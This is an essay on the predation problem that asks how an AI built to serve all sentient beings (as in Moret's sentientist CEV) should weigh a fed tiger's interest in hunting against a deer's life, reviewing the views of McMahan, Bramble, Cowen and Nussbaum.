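# Should a predator's interest in hunting count against its prey? The question for an AI that serves all sentient beings

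## The hunting interest, and an AI meant to serve all sentient beings

A predator has to eat and its prey has to avoid being eaten, so their interests conflict. If animal suffering matters morally, a deer's pain is presumably bad whether a human hunter or a tiger causes it, and a person able to stop the tiger seems to have a reason to do so. Philosophers call this the predation problem. For most of its history it has been theoretical, because nobody could protect wild prey on any scale without starving the predators or wrecking the forest. But some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now propose that a very capable system should serve the interests of every being that can suffer, and the problem would be practical for such a system.

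In the case used throughout this discussion, a tiger would kill a deer this evening, but an AI that watches over the forest can instead feed the tiger meat produced without killing any sentient animal. The AI can also keep the food web stable, so that the deer it saves don't multiply until they strip the forest and starve. That is a large assumption, but it holds throughout because without it the moral question would become an ecological one. The tiger will eat well either way. But its body and instincts suit it to stalking, chasing and killing, and if the AI keeps it from the deer, it may lose something that meat can't replace. Does that loss count against the terror and death of the deer, and if so, how heavily?

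### What the AI is for

Sentientism is the view that every being able to feel good or bad experiences, including tigers and deer, matters morally for its own sake. An AI's value target is whatever its makers build it to promote or respect, which depends on whose interests count and how they combine. Sentientism settles only whose interests count. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Adrià Moret adopts the researcher Seth Baum's list of choices that designers cannot leave to the AI itself: standing (whose views or interests go in), measurement (how the AI identifies them) and aggregation (how it merges them into one guide to action). Even if both animals have standing, someone must still work out what the tiger's wish to hunt is really for, which is a problem of measurement, and weigh that wish against the deer's interests, which is a problem of aggregation.

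The best-known proposal of this family concerns only humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) gives the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for B, because he would choose B if he knew the facts. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the same idea to humankind. Under CEV, an AI should act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown, together, into people closer to the ones we would like to be. It should act only where these extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky's later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, illustrates this condition with two cases. Nearly everyone, on reflection, would object to an AI that turned them into paperclips, but people may never agree about pizza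 toppings, so the AI should not intervene in that choice.

The extrapolation base is the set of beings whose wishes the AI extrapolates. In CEV, it consists of the humans now alive. Moret's sentientist coherent extrapolated volition (SCEV) widens it to all sentient beings, present and future, and aims to fulfill whatever they all "would agree that they want, if given much longer to think about it" and under better conditions than the real ones. This base includes both the tiger and the deer. The AI would build a detailed model of each mind and work out how its preferences would change with more knowledge and greater powers of reflection, without altering the animal itself. Moret admits that nobody has any idea what the model of a reflective squirrel would prefer.

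Arbital lists three reasons to leave animals out of the base and rely on humans, who might decide to look after animals if they reflected for long enough. First, people could be wrong that mammals matter. An extrapolation from human wishes would correct that error, whereas including mammals in the base might make it permanent. Second, extrapolated animals might have preferences that humans would regret including. Yudkowsky imagines existing animals choosing a world in which they become "God-Emperors" and rule over other animals that suffer. Third, not everyone cares about animals, so it seems fair to Yudkowsky that those who do should use some of their own influence over the future to protect them.

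Moret answers with two imaginary proposals. One extrapolates only the wishes of the chief executive whose laboratory first builds the AI, and the other only the wishes of men. After enough reflection, the executive or the men might want to treat everybody else as equals. We would still reject both proposals, because the people left out would count only as far as those included came to care about them, and there is a real chance that nobody would care enough. Animals are in the same position under CEV, and humans have a worse record of caring about them. Moret takes factory farming as evidence of how little animals can rely on human concern. Moret also thinks the stakes are higher for animals. A civilisation that neglected them might carry wild animals to other planets, or simulate them in vast numbers, and so cause far more suffering than Earth has ever seen.

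This is a good argument about who should be in the base, but it does less to address Yudkowsky's worry about strange preferences. The executive could give the employees most of what they want without much harm to anyone, whereas the tiger wants, or seems to want, to hunt the deer. Moret replies that the victims' wishes would count heavily against any such outcome, but this leaves open what a predator would want on reflection. Moret also does not recommend outright that anyone build SCEV. A botched attempt could create suffering minds that the AI failed to recognise, and a backlash from people who prefer CEV could leave animals worse off than a more modest target would.

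The question of how to weigh the tiger's interest in hunting also arises for targets other than SCEV. Under CEV, hunting would matter to the extent that humans, on reflection, cared about it for the tiger's sake. A target that only added up good and bad feelings would count whatever the tiger felt when it hunted or when it could not. Every sentientist target has to assign some weight to the tiger's interest, even if that weight is zero.

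### The food interest and the hunting interest

A predator's food interest is its interest in getting enough to eat, which meat from another source could meet. Its hunting interest is its interest in stalking, chasing, catching and killing, apart from being fed. In the wild, hunting serves both interests, and hunger is so urgent that it is hard to tell what else the animal gets from the hunt. If an AI stopped a tiger from hunting and gave it no other food, the tiger would starve. We would then have to weigh the tiger's life against the lives of all the deer it must eat. That is a hard question, but answering it would not tell us whether the hunting interest counts.

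Older writing on the subject relied heavily on this kind of necessity. The theologian William Paley thought the fact that animals eat one another was a weak defence of human meat-eating, since predators "have no power to support life by any other means" and people do. Henry Salt, an English campaigner for animals, quotes the passage in the revised edition of *Animals' Rights Considered in Relation to Social Progress* (Salt, 1922). A tiger that is already fed no longer has the excuse Paley allowed it. It is still not a moral agent and deserves no blame for wanting the deer. But an AI deciding whether to let it have the deer can no longer appeal to the tiger's survival, and could justify the hunt only by the tiger's interest in hunting.

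A tiger's interest in hunting could matter in at least three ways. A tiger that is motivated to hunt but prevented from doing so may be frustrated, which is bad for it. It might also miss out on the pleasure of hunting without feeling the lack of it. Or hunting might be good for the tiger whether or not it would notice the absence, much as some people think that knowing the truth is good for a person who would be just as happy deceived. We can learn about frustration, and perhaps a little about pleasure, from studies of captive predators, but these studies cannot show whether hunting is good for an animal that would never miss it.

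Salt discussed an early version of the fed tiger, the caged animals in the menageries of his day. Defenders of menageries argued that these animals were better off because they no longer lived in constant fear and insecurity. Salt called this an arbitrary supposition and answered that a quick death might, for all anyone knew, be preferable to "a protracted death-in-life". But unlike the AI's tiger, which keeps its forest and range and loses only the kill, the menagerie animals lived in cells with barely room to turn round. They had lost nearly everything, so we can't tell how much of their misery came from having nothing to hunt.

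### Four things the AI might do

The AI could leave hunting alone. The tiger would keep hunting, and the AI would frustrate nobody, but it would let a deer die that it could have saved.

The AI could instead feed the tiger, keep it from living prey and provide a substitute, meaning an activity or object that lets a predator use its hunting behaviour without a sentient victim. The substitute could be a moving lure, or a ball like the one a zoo gives its tiger in an example from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. This may well leave a living animal frustrated, because the tiger still has the drive to hunt and the AI keeps it from the deer. How badly it fares depends on the quality of the substitute. The residual harm is whatever harm remains once the tiger has food and the best available substitute, and much of the disagreement is about its size. An AI that supplied only food would do more harm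 than that.

Another possibility is to let predatory species die out, for instance through contraception. Living tigers could go on hunting until they died, though they would kill deer in the meantime, and tigers that never exist would not be deprived of anything. The policy therefore need not frustrate any tiger's wish to hunt, but it might frustrate a wish to mate or raise cubs, which is a different harm.

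The last option is redesign, which means changing later generations of a predatory species so that they neither need nor want to hunt. Living tigers again keep their habits, and their altered descendants have no desire to hunt that could be frustrated. A person who objects to peaceable tigers, or to a forest without tigers, therefore needs a reason other than the frustration of that desire. They might value the species itself, or believe that an animal that does not hunt is not living a tiger's life.

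So frustrating the drive to hunt harms animals that already have it. The harm need not be permanent, since an AI could give this generation of tigers substitutes for hunting and redesign the next to lack the drive. Who would have a say in such a plan depends on the value target. Under SCEV, the AI acts at each moment on the extrapolated wishes of the beings that exist at that moment. Unborn tigers would therefore have no vote on whether more tigers should be born, though living tigers might have views about it.

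### Ritchie, Salt and Clark

The debate began as an attempt to ridicule animal rights. In the first edition of *Animals' Rights* (1892), Salt claimed for animals the "restricted freedom" to live a natural life. He took the phrase from the philosopher Herbert Spencer, who held that each man may do as he wills so long as he does not infringe the equal liberty of another. The Scottish philosopher David George Ritchie replied in *Natural Rights* (1895) that anyone who took this seriously would have to police the whole of nature. "Must we not protect the weak among them against the strong?" he asked. He also asked whether we should execute blackbirds for eating worms or starve them slowly in captivity on a vegetarian diet, and whether we should keep the cat indoors at night for the sake of the mice. Ritchie thought the conclusion absurd and rejected the rights that led to it.

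Salt's principle does not settle the matter, because each animal can appeal to it. Hunting is as natural a life as a tiger could have, but Spencer's proviso would forbid any liberty the tiger takes at the expense of the deer's. Salt's reply to Ritchie, also from 1895, discusses a tiger that has escaped from its cage. He argued that the tiger's right to be spared needless torture does not oblige us to let it eat us. That argument concerns self-defence, whereas the deer needs somebody else to defend it. Salt answered the objection that "nature is one with rapine" by saying that competition is not the only law of life, and cited Peter Kropotkin's articles on mutual aid among animals. This is fair as natural history, but it does not help the deer. Salt was still arguing with Ritchie five years later in *The Rights of Animals* (1900), where he rested the case on the evolutionary kinship of humans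 and other animals.

Stephen Clark reopened the question in "The Rights of Wild Things" (1979), an article whose abstract appears in the bibliography *Wild animal welfare*. Clark contended that a duty to defend prey either does not follow from animal rights, or follows in the abstract but not in practice, or is not absurd. He had two serious practical obstacles in mind. Caribou that no wolf hunts will multiply, overgraze and starve, and very few people can devote their lives to defending mice. The AI in the tiger's forest removes both obstacles, since it can keep the food web stable and has time to defend the mice. Clark's appeal to practice then fails, so either animal rights do not require anyone to protect the deer, or they do and we should accept the result.

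Writers hold four positions on the fed tiger. Some think the tiger loses something, but that the suffering and death of its prey outweigh the loss. Others think a good enough substitute satisfies the interest in hunting, because the tiger needs to use its powers but doesn't need a victim. A third group holds that hunting is part of a tiger's good, so an AI that ends it takes away something the AI owes the tiger, however well the tiger eats. A fourth denies that an interest in killing others gives the tiger any claim, which would leave nothing on the tiger's side to weigh.

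## McMahan's view: the suffering of prey outweighs what predators gain

In *The Meat Eaters* (2010), an essay for *The New York Times*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan concluded that we have reason to want every carnivorous species to die out. He called the conclusion heretical, and most of the readers who commented were indignant. He later rewrote the essay as a much longer book chapter, *The Moral Problem of Predation* (2015). The chapter deals only with prey that can suffer and can have lives worth living. It argues that we have a strong moral reason to protect them from predators, though other considerations might override that reason.

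### Suffering as a reason to intervene

McMahan argues that suffering is bad in itself for whoever feels it. He borrows a point from the philosopher Thomas Nagel that a person in severe pain thinks this experience ought to stop, whoever is having it, and that this thought doesn't depend on the sufferer's species. Most people accept that we shouldn't make animals suffer when we could easily avoid it, because suffering is bad for them. But the suffering is just as bad for a gazelle when a tiger tears it open as when a person does. So anyone who can prevent the gazelle's suffering has a reason to do so. The main limit in the 2010 essay is that the intervention must not cause anything worse than what it prevents.

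To appeal to intuition, McMahan describes a video in which lions are about to kill a baby water buffalo until a herd of adults drives them off. He says viewers feel relieved, even though they know that the lions are not cruel and may go hungry. Yet most people think it preposterous to try to reduce predation in general. McMahan distrusts their disbelief and compares it to white Southerners' agreement before the American Civil War that slavery was permissible. The comparison shows that a common belief can be wrong, but it gives us no reason to trust the viewers' relief, since a film that followed a starving lion cub might leave the same people hoping for a kill.

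McMahan also concedes that our reason not to cause suffering is generally stronger than our reason to prevent it, so he puts giving up factory-farmed meat ahead of rescuing gazelles.

### What the extinction of tigers would cost

McMahan mostly weighs the suffering of prey against the value of predatory species, and says little about the interests of individual predators. He means impersonal value, which doesn't depend on being good for anyone. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that people regard species as sacred in this way. Few of us want engineers to create new species of birds, but we think it's important not to wipe out an existing one.

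In 2010 McMahan doubted that species had special value. Biologists have no agreed way of telling where one species ends and another begins, and he saw no reason why donkeys as a group should have a value that mules lack merely because donkeys can breed. Alexandre Erler, in *Should we rid the world of carnivores if we could?*, replied that this was too hasty, and that the disappearance of lions and tigers would be a significant loss to the planet. In his 2015 chapter, McMahan grants that the disappearance of a species is generally a loss, and argues only that other things can outweigh it. If a dwindling carnivorous species preyed solely on the people of one remote region, and they had to either exterminate it or go on losing their children to it, hardly anyone would tell them to preserve it. And if human suffering can outweigh the value of a species, animal suffering can too, unless it counts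 for far less.

McMahan disagrees with people who think animal suffering counts for less because animals have a lower moral status. He gives the example of an orphaned infant whose genetic condition leaves it with the mental capacities of a newborn and a few months to live. The infant lacks the rationality and self-consciousness that are supposed to raise a person's status above an animal's. Few of us would say that its pain therefore matters less than an adult's, and it is hard to see why an intelligent dog's pain should matter less than the infant's.

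McMahan applies this argument to the Siberian tiger. Several hundred remain in the wild, and their number has been low for so long that any ecological damage from their decline has already occurred. People could let them disappear, with little further effect on the region, or restore a much larger population to their former range. If both courses are ecologically safe, bringing the tigers back would mean more terror, pain and early death among other animals, indefinitely. McMahan therefore thinks we have reason to let the tigers die out there, unless another predator would take their place. In *Comments on: The Meat Eaters*, an earlier online discussion of his essay, McMahan (2010) was more accommodating, allowing that it might be important to keep some Siberian tigers permanently, partly because their existence is valuable in itself.

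This case concerns how many tigers there should be. An AI that feeds a tiger and keeps it from killing a deer one evening doesn't make tigers rarer, so it affects the tiger's own interests but not the value of the species. McMahan pays much less attention to those interests.

### One meal against many

McMahan discusses what predators gain in a single paragraph. He quotes Arthur Schopenhauer, who denied that there is more pleasure in the world than pain and suggested testing the claim by comparing the feelings of an animal that is devouring another with those of its victim. Schopenhauer thought it obvious that the eater's pleasure does not make up for the victim's pain. McMahan adds that even if Schopenhauer were wrong, most kills would still do far more harm than good, because one meal for the predator deprives the prey of a great many meals that it would have enjoyed. He also sees no sign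 that meat-eaters generally enjoy their food more than plant-eaters do.

The comparison is plausible if the prey's remaining years would have been good ones. A tiger may feed on one deer for several days, but the deer might have grazed for years. In the 2010 discussion, the philosopher Oscar Horta argued that most sentient wild animals die very soon after they become sentient, and suffer more than they enjoy. McMahan said his own view was closest to Horta's, but that he lacked the expertise to be confident of it. If an animal's future held more misery than pleasure, an early death would not harm it on balance, and the meals it lost could not count against the predator. This objection probably doesn't apply to the deer in our example. Horta was thinking mainly of animals that lay hundreds or thousands of eggs, whereas an adult deer has already survived its most dangerous months, and an AI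 is there to keep it from starving.

A bigger problem is that McMahan compares only the pleasures of eating. A tiger that gets its meat from the AI keeps these pleasures, so his paragraph identifies no loss to the tiger. He doesn't mention that the tiger may lose the chase and the kill, or that it may suffer frustration. His critics don't seem to have pressed him on this. The blog post *Tigers all the way down* (2010) lists the four objections he answered that September: that herbivores would multiply and starve, that human beings should perhaps be the first to go, that he had ignored the suffering of plants, and that he had ignored the case of bacteria, viruses and insects.

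The many-meals argument probably extends to the pleasure of hunting. However much a hunt thrills the tiger, a successful one deprives the deer of years of whatever deer enjoy. Frustration is harder to fit into the argument because it can't be divided up by the number of deer killed. A tiger that can't hunt might be restless now and then, or it might be miserable every day for the rest of its life. We would have to compare its frustration over that whole period with the harm to all the deer it would have killed during it. There would be a lot of deer, so McMahan's conclusion may well hold, but he would need to know how bad the frustration is, which he can't learn by counting meals.

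### How much prey suffer

How much the deer suffers is also uncertain. McMahan says a kill can last a quarter of an hour or more. Ty Raterman (2008), in *An Environmentalist's Lament on Predation*, quotes the zoologist Hans Kruuk on four hyenas that chased a wildebeest for three kilometres and began eating it while it was still on its feet. It died about ten minutes after it stopped running. Lions strangle their prey, which can take an hour with an adult wildebeest.

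Some people speculate that the brain of a captured animal releases large amounts of natural painkillers. McMahan grants that there is evidence on both sides. Some soldiers have fought on without noticing grave wounds, while some survivors of animal attacks remember agony and terror. He supposes that some prey go numb and others suffer terribly, but he thinks a high proportion suffer, given the evolutionary function of pain.

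That inference is weak, since numbness could also help a wounded deer survive by letting it keep running. His other observation is better. Even with the possibility of numbness, few of us would be indifferent between a death without violence and being torn apart by wild dogs, and that is a reason not to rely on the deer feeling nothing.

An AI might try to make the kill painless instead. The philosopher Lori Gruen has suggested looking for ways to minimise the pain of prey, and Paula Casal, in the 2010 discussion, imagined putting sedatives in the predator's saliva. The tiger could then still hunt, and the deer would feel the fear of the chase but little pain. McMahan objects that we have reason to preserve the deer's life as well as to spare it suffering, a claim he defends elsewhere. For him, the deer's lost years would still count against a painless kill, though someone who thinks death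 is no great loss to a deer could accept it.

### Two methods that leave living tigers hunting

McMahan suggests ending predation either by sterilising predators until their species dies out or by making heritable genetic changes so that their descendants eat plants. He accepts that almost any such attempt would be reckless now, because herbivores might multiply until they starved and so suffer more than before. But he expects the science of ecology to advance, and thinks selective sterilisation could limit the herbivores too. On an island in Lake Superior, inbreeding is killing off the wolves, and some ecologists want to bring in more before the moose strip the vegetation. McMahan argues that if contraception could control the moose, the only advantage of restoring the wolves would be that it might be cheaper.

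Neither of McMahan's methods stops a living tiger from hunting, which is largely why his work does not discuss the frustration of a tiger that cannot hunt. In 2010 he imagined a chemical that made animals sterile and lengthened their lives, to show that a species could go extinct without harm to its members. Whether redesigning a species wrongs it is a separate question.

Other people who discussed the essay came closer to the AI's choice. In the National Humanities Center's online forum *The Meat Eaters* (2010), Victor Tadros pointed out that the suffering predators cause gives us a reason to prevent them from killing, which is not the same as a reason to prevent them from existing. Tom Rowe proposed putting machines in the wild that would make meat to suit whichever predator approached, and expected most predators to prefer it to prey they had to chase. Erler thought we could keep carnivores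 as long as they did not need to hunt other sentient creatures. Rowe and Erler seem to assume that an animal with no need to hunt will be content not to. If the drive to hunt is partly independent of hunger, some tigers will still hunt deer after the machine has fed them.

### Stopping a hunt tonight

If an AI waited for the last tigers to die of old age, the tigers would keep killing deer in the meantime, and those deaths are as bad as any later ones. The story of the buffalo calf suggests that McMahan would want the AI to step in. He sides with the calf even though the lions may go hungry, and the AI's tiger would not go hungry. But if suffering is bad whoever feels it and whatever causes it, the tiger's frustration is bad too. The AI would cause that frustration but only prevent the deer's pain. Given McMahan's concession about causing and preventing, the tiger's frustration should weigh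 somewhat more than an equal amount of suffering in the deer, though he never says how much more.

He has a possible answer, since he accepts that we may use force to stop people from inflicting unjustified suffering on others. Perhaps harming an attacker to stop the attack doesn't need the special justification that causing harm usually needs. The economist Tyler Cowen relies on a similar idea in *Policing Nature* (2003). We stop a man who is trying to kill people even if he is insane and blameless, and we would stop a tornado that threatened a town, though a tornado is not an agent at all. So the tiger's innocence is no reason to let it carry on. But stopping a tornado harms nobody, so that example doesn't show what the AI owes the tiger. The insane attacker is a closer comparison, and once we have locked him up, we still think that his misery matters and that his keepers should reduce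 it where they can.

Cowen wants governments to count harm to carnivores in a policy's favour. An eagle kills hundreds of animals over its life, and even if an eagle matters more than its prey, he doubts it matters enough to outweigh so many victims. Any discount on animals' interests applies to the eagle as well as its prey. He would spend less on saving endangered carnivores such as the Florida panther and weaken or remove the laws against hunting carnivores, since tiger hunting pays for itself.

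This makes some sense as a rule of thumb for wild carnivores, but it hides the carnivore's loss within the overall gain. When a hunter shoots a tiger, the tiger loses its life, and the animals it would have killed benefit. If an AI has already stopped the tiger from killing, making the tiger more miserable saves no more deer. An AI that shared Cowen's concern for individual animals would have to count the tiger's frustration as a harm and look for ways to reduce it.

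### Letting animals be

Some defenders of animals think we should leave predators alone out of respect. Tom Regan, who wrote *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), held that our main duty to wild animals is to "let them be", because predators and prey are generally competent to get on with their lives. Gruen agrees, adding that paternalism is appropriate for children but not for individuals who can live freely in their own ways.

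McMahan replies that a species may be competent to survive while its individual members are not. In some species, only about one in a hundred animals born reaches adulthood. He compares the objection to John Stuart Mill and Michael Walzer's argument against military intervention, which holds that the members of a political community should settle the terms of their common life among themselves. McMahan sees some truth in this for a single community, but he thinks it fails when one group within a state sets out to exterminate another, as in Rwanda in 1994. He considers the position of prey even more hopeless, because predators will never reach an agreement with them.

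This is a good answer on behalf of the deer, which has no way of life that the AI's protection would override. The AI isn't being paternalistic towards the tiger either, since it acts for the deer's sake. But it does restrict what the tiger can do with its own powers, and here the comparison with Rwanda is less helpful. Nobody thinks a killer there lost anything valuable when someone stopped him, but some people think a tiger would.

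Raterman takes the milder view that we should regret predation but need not prevent it. A compassionate person who watches hyenas eat a wildebeest alive will wish that the world worked differently, and can still admire hyenas. Intervention usually has serious drawbacks, but Raterman concedes to Cowen that it sometimes doesn't, and so offers another reason for restraint. A parent who thinks a grown son is engaged to the wrong person may say nothing, out of respect for his autonomy. Similar respect might give us reason to leave predators alone, except in unusual cases, such as when a wolf attacks the family's puppy. But the son is mainly risking his own happiness, while a predator kills another animal. His autonomy would be a poor reason to keep quiet if he were planning to hurt his fiancée.

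Raterman holds that predation is bad partly because death frustrates the prey's desires, and this reasoning applies to the tiger as well. Raterman says that frustrating a desire need not be regrettable if the desire is ill-informed, conflicts with the animal's other desires or is a passing impulse. The tiger's desire to hunt doesn't obviously have any of these faults. So it would be regrettable for an AI to frustrate that desire, even if the AI was right to do so.

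### Bramble on the harm to living predators

In *Painlessly Killing Predators* (online 2020), Ben Bramble looks more closely at how intervention would affect predators that are already alive. He compares genetically modifying predators with killing them all painlessly, on the large assumption that people could control the ecological effects. He argues that modification would not deprive later generations of the pleasure of hunting, because those particular animals would never have existed without it. But the parents of modified animals would lose out, because they could no longer enjoy teaching their young to hunt or eating with them, and might become confused or even depressed.

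Bramble thinks sterilisation would be even worse, because many predators would feel unbearable pain at being unable to reproduce and at watching their species die out. This is hard to believe of a mostly solitary animal like the tiger, which cannot know how many other tigers there are. Bramble himself says that the claims about confusion and depression still need scientific confirmation and are likely to hold only for the more cognitively sophisticated predators.

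Bramble concludes that painlessly killing predators would be better than modifying them and might one day be justifiable. *Nature without Suffering* (2024), which puts predation's share of deaths among land vertebrates at 55 per cent, argues instead for turning predators into herbivores. Bramble has another reason for preferring a quick method, which is that modification would also alter when prey breed, and therefore which prey are born. Most of the animals in the safer world would never have existed without the modification, so it would not have made them better off. Bramble doubts that reducing harm has any value unless some particular animal benefits. McMahan does not seem to share this doubt, since he speaks of a future in which "different animals" live longer. If Bramble is right, slow methods achieve much less than they appear to, whereas a deer that an AI rescues tonight certainly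 benefits. His argument therefore favours stopping hunts now, which would frustrate living tigers.

Bramble comes closest to discussing this frustration in a thought experiment. An evil scientist has brainwashed a large group of people to seek out and kill others. Nobody can cure them, and the scientist has programmed them to feel intense pain if anyone locks them up or prevents the killings. Bramble thinks that we should kill them painlessly if the only alternative is to let them continue. Their suffering from being stopped, however great, is a reason to kill them painlessly rather than imprison them, but it is no reason to let them kill.

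The AI has an option that is missing from this story. It can keep the tiger alive, feed it and give it something to chase. If the drive to hunt kept the tiger in constant torment, painless killing might be kinder. But a tiger that is mostly content with its meat and a moving lure has years of good life ahead of it, and killing it to spare it some restlessness would be absurd.

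## Nussbaum's view: let predators use the drive without a victim

McMahan and Bramble weigh what predators lose against what their victims suffer. Martha Nussbaum hopes to avoid most of that weighing. She thinks a tiger needs to use its hunting abilities but may be able to do so without killing anything. She first made the argument in a Tanner Lecture (2003), repeated it in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), and revised it in *Justice for Animals* (2023). It rests on a theory of justice she had already developed for human beings.

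### The capabilities approach

Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen start by asking what people are actually able to do and be. A capability, in their sense, is a real opportunity, which a person may choose not to take. Someone who is fasting, unlike someone who is starving, has the capability to be well fed. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, among them life, bodily health, play, and affiliation, which means living with others and having their respect. In her view, a society is minimally just only if it brings everyone up to an adequate level, or threshold, of each.

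Nussbaum thinks nobody may trade these thresholds off against one another, because more of one entitlement doesn't make up for the lack of another. She imagines a government that takes away a citizen's free speech on Tuesdays between three and four, and in return gives him double the welfare and health care every day. She thinks this misunderstands what a basic entitlement is. A society also may not push one person below a threshold because others would gain more than he loses. On her view, then, an AI couldn't compensate a tiger for a life of idleness by doubling its meat ration, and McMahan's comparison of meals wouldn't settle the question.

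Nussbaum extends the approach to every sentient animal and judges each by its own form of life. In *The Moral Status of Animals*, an essay drawn from *Frontiers of Justice*, Nussbaum (2006) argues that failing to teach a chimpanzee language does it no injustice, since chimpanzees communicate perfectly well among themselves. She also argues that a deprivation can wrong an animal that doesn't feel it. An animal kept in a small cage all its life probably can't dream of running about, but she thinks even comfortable immobility would be wrong for a horse or a gorilla. For the same reason, she would probably ban the declawing of cats, even if it never hurt them.

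So far hunting seems to qualify for protection, since tigers characteristically hunt. But Nussbaum doesn't take her norms directly from nature, which she considers violent and wasteful, as John Stuart Mill did. People have a capacity for cruelty, and nobody owes them support in using it. Someone therefore has to judge whether each of an animal's powers is good, as well as central to its life. Hunting is plainly central to a tiger's life, but it is less clear that hunting is good.

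### Two descriptions of one behaviour

The law stops people from harming one another, and we still expect them to live well. Nussbaum is inclined to treat animals' harmful powers the same way and leave them off the list. But a lion can't learn to live at peace as a person can. She says a lion that can't exercise its predatory capacity "appears to suffer greatly", and that it is hard to maintain that such an animal is flourishing. Leaving hunting off the list would therefore neglect the lion's welfare, but including it would protect an activity that kills gazelles.

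Nussbaum's solution is to describe the behaviour in two ways. On a specific description, a tiger that kills a gazelle is exercising a capability to kill small animals. Nussbaum thinks this capability has no ethical value of its own, so a society need not protect it and may sometimes restrain it. On a more general description, the tiger is exercising its predatory nature and so avoiding the pain of frustration. That capability "may well have value, if the pain of frustration is considerable". Since the general description doesn't mention a victim, something other than a gazelle might satisfy the tiger's drive. An AI could then have a duty to provide such an outlet without having a duty to provide prey.

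This argument ties the value of the outlet to the pain of frustration and leaves out pleasure. At a public conversation between Bendik-Keymer and Nussbaum, published in *Boston Review*, an audience member suggested that hunting species find powerful fulfilment in a successful hunt, and asked whether justice requires us to provide for it. A tiger could be free of frustration and still lack that fulfilment. In her lecture, Nussbaum says that some of the pleasures animals take in harming other animals may be bad, like those of a circus audience, and that bad pleasures perhaps shouldn't count. The comparison is unfair to the tiger, which has no idea that it is doing anything wrong. The tiger may also enjoy the chase without enjoying the deer's pain, and a moving lure might give it much the same thrill.

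### The ball, the string and the meatballs

Nussbaum's main example is a tiger at the Bronx Zoo. She says zoos had noticed that their predators had too little chance to use their hunting powers, and had to consider whether to give a tiger a live gazelle. The Bronx Zoo gave its tiger a large ball on a rope, whose weight and resistance stood in for the gazelle's. "The tiger seems satisfied," Nussbaum writes. She thinks such solutions are the most ethically sound wherever predators live under direct human control.

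Cat owners do something similar in another example from *Frontiers of Justice*, which Cripps (2010) mentions in *Saving the Polar Bear, Saving the World*. They encourage their cats to chase paper on a string and discourage them from hunting mice and birds. Nussbaum returned to cats in "A Peopled Wilderness", a December 2022 essay in The New York Review of Books taken from *Justice for Animals*. She says we steer an aggressive child towards competitive sport and a cat towards a toy or a scratching post.

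In the same essay she discusses the leopards at the San Diego Zoo, which mostly eat ground meat, with an occasional bone, thawed rabbit or sheep carcass. The keepers sometimes roll part of the food into meatballs and hide them around the enclosure to keep the leopards' hunting skills sharp. Nussbaum accepts this practice but objects to the meat, because buying it moves the suffering from the hunt to a factory farm that visitors never see. She would much prefer laboratory-grown or plant-based meat, and thinks even meat from a humanely killed animal would be better. Her objection applies to most ways of feeding a tiger today, but not to the AI in our forest, whose meat comes from no sentient animal.

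Each of these substitutes reproduces a different part of the hunt. The ball gives the tiger something heavy to grapple with, but it doesn't run away and the tiger can't eat it. The string lets a cat stalk and pounce. The leopard searches for the meatballs and eats them, but nothing flees from it. All of these animals use their predatory nature to some extent, but Nussbaum doesn't say how much of the hunt a substitute must include.

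### From *Frontiers of Justice* to *Justice for Animals*

In her earlier work, Nussbaum used the general description mainly to solve a problem about captive animals. A zookeeper already controls a tiger's life and has to decide what to put in its enclosure. *Frontiers of Justice Ch 6*, a set of teaching notes on the book, also summarises her views on wild predators. Like McMahan, she held that we have a reason to spare a gazelle a painful death, so perhaps we should protect gazelles where we can do so without massive intervention. But she thought we must also consider the predator's needs.

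By 2022 Nussbaum had stopped distinguishing between captive and wild animals. Even the largest African reserves depend on governments to keep out poachers and spray for tsetse flies, and human activity affects every animal in the sea and the air. All predators therefore live under some degree of human stewardship, so the Bronx Zoo's question applies, at least in principle, to all of them.

In The New York Review of Books she gives a new reason for preferring the general description. She says a cat inherits a general tendency that it can express in more than one way. In a world that many species share, everyone has to hold back some behaviour so that all can live in peace. She concludes that we should adopt the general description unless we have "overwhelming evidence" against it, such as evidence that cats are depressed and miserable if they can't kill birds. She says the evidence doesn't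 show this.

That puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks a predator needs real prey. Nussbaum's general description has also changed. In 2003 the valuable capability was to exercise a predatory nature "so as to avoid" frustration, which makes the exercise sound like merely a means of relief. In 2022 it was to exercise predatory capacities *and* avoid frustration. Nussbaum doesn't comment on the difference and may not have intended one, but the later wording allows that an idle tiger could be perfectly content and still be missing something.

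Meanwhile she became less confident about tigers. Replying to letters about the essay from the readers Perry Link and Adam Wilkins, she wrote that we have "no real idea" how far a substitute would satisfy a tiger or an eagle. She also points out that wild predators did not evolve to learn from people as cats and dogs did, which makes cats a poor guide. It seems rash to assume that substitutes work for tigers until overwhelming evidence shows that they don't. The assumption is easier to defend as a way of choosing which mistake to risk, because a tiger is frustrated if we wrongly believe that a lure is enough, whereas deer die needlessly if we wrongly believe that it isn't.

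### Why she leaves wild tigers alone

For now, Nussbaum would do very little about predation in the wild because, like McMahan, she thinks large-scale interference would probably end in disaster. Keeping predators away from prey would also require separate enclosures, which would turn a reserve into a bad, old-fashioned zoo.

She does support some small measures. She wants people to stop making money from kills like the one she saw in Botswana, where tourists watched wild dogs tear an antelope apart. She approves, on balance, of a sanctuary near Wellington in New Zealand, where a high fence keeps rats and cats away from birds that never evolved to escape them, though she concedes that the excluded animals then hunt elsewhere. She also welcomes the strong enclosure that park staff in Chicago put around a nest of rare piping plovers after a skunk ate the first eggs. Predators later seem to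 have killed two of the four chicks, but she thinks it would probably have been wrong to protect them further, since they would not have learned how to be adult plovers.

The AI in the tiger's forest can keep the food web stable and may be able to guard deer without fences. Nussbaum told her correspondents that if we find ways to avoid the harm predators do, we should consider trying them. In *Nature, Toothless and Declawed* (The New Atlantis, 2023), a review of Nussbaum's book, Clare Coffey reports that Nussbaum would ideally have us feed tigers humanely killed or laboratory-grown meat and encourage substitute behaviour, as we do with cats. Nussbaum would therefore presumably accept the AI's plan if the substitute satisfied the tiger.

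Even then, one of Nussbaum's reservations would remain. She considers the freedom to settle important matters for themselves part of what is good for wild animals, and would think it a bad result if they all came to depend completely on human arrangements. An AI that delivers a tiger's meals and chooses its lures takes away much of that freedom. Her remark about the plovers suggests that the deer could be worse off too, since a deer that never has to run from anything may not develop fully as a deer.

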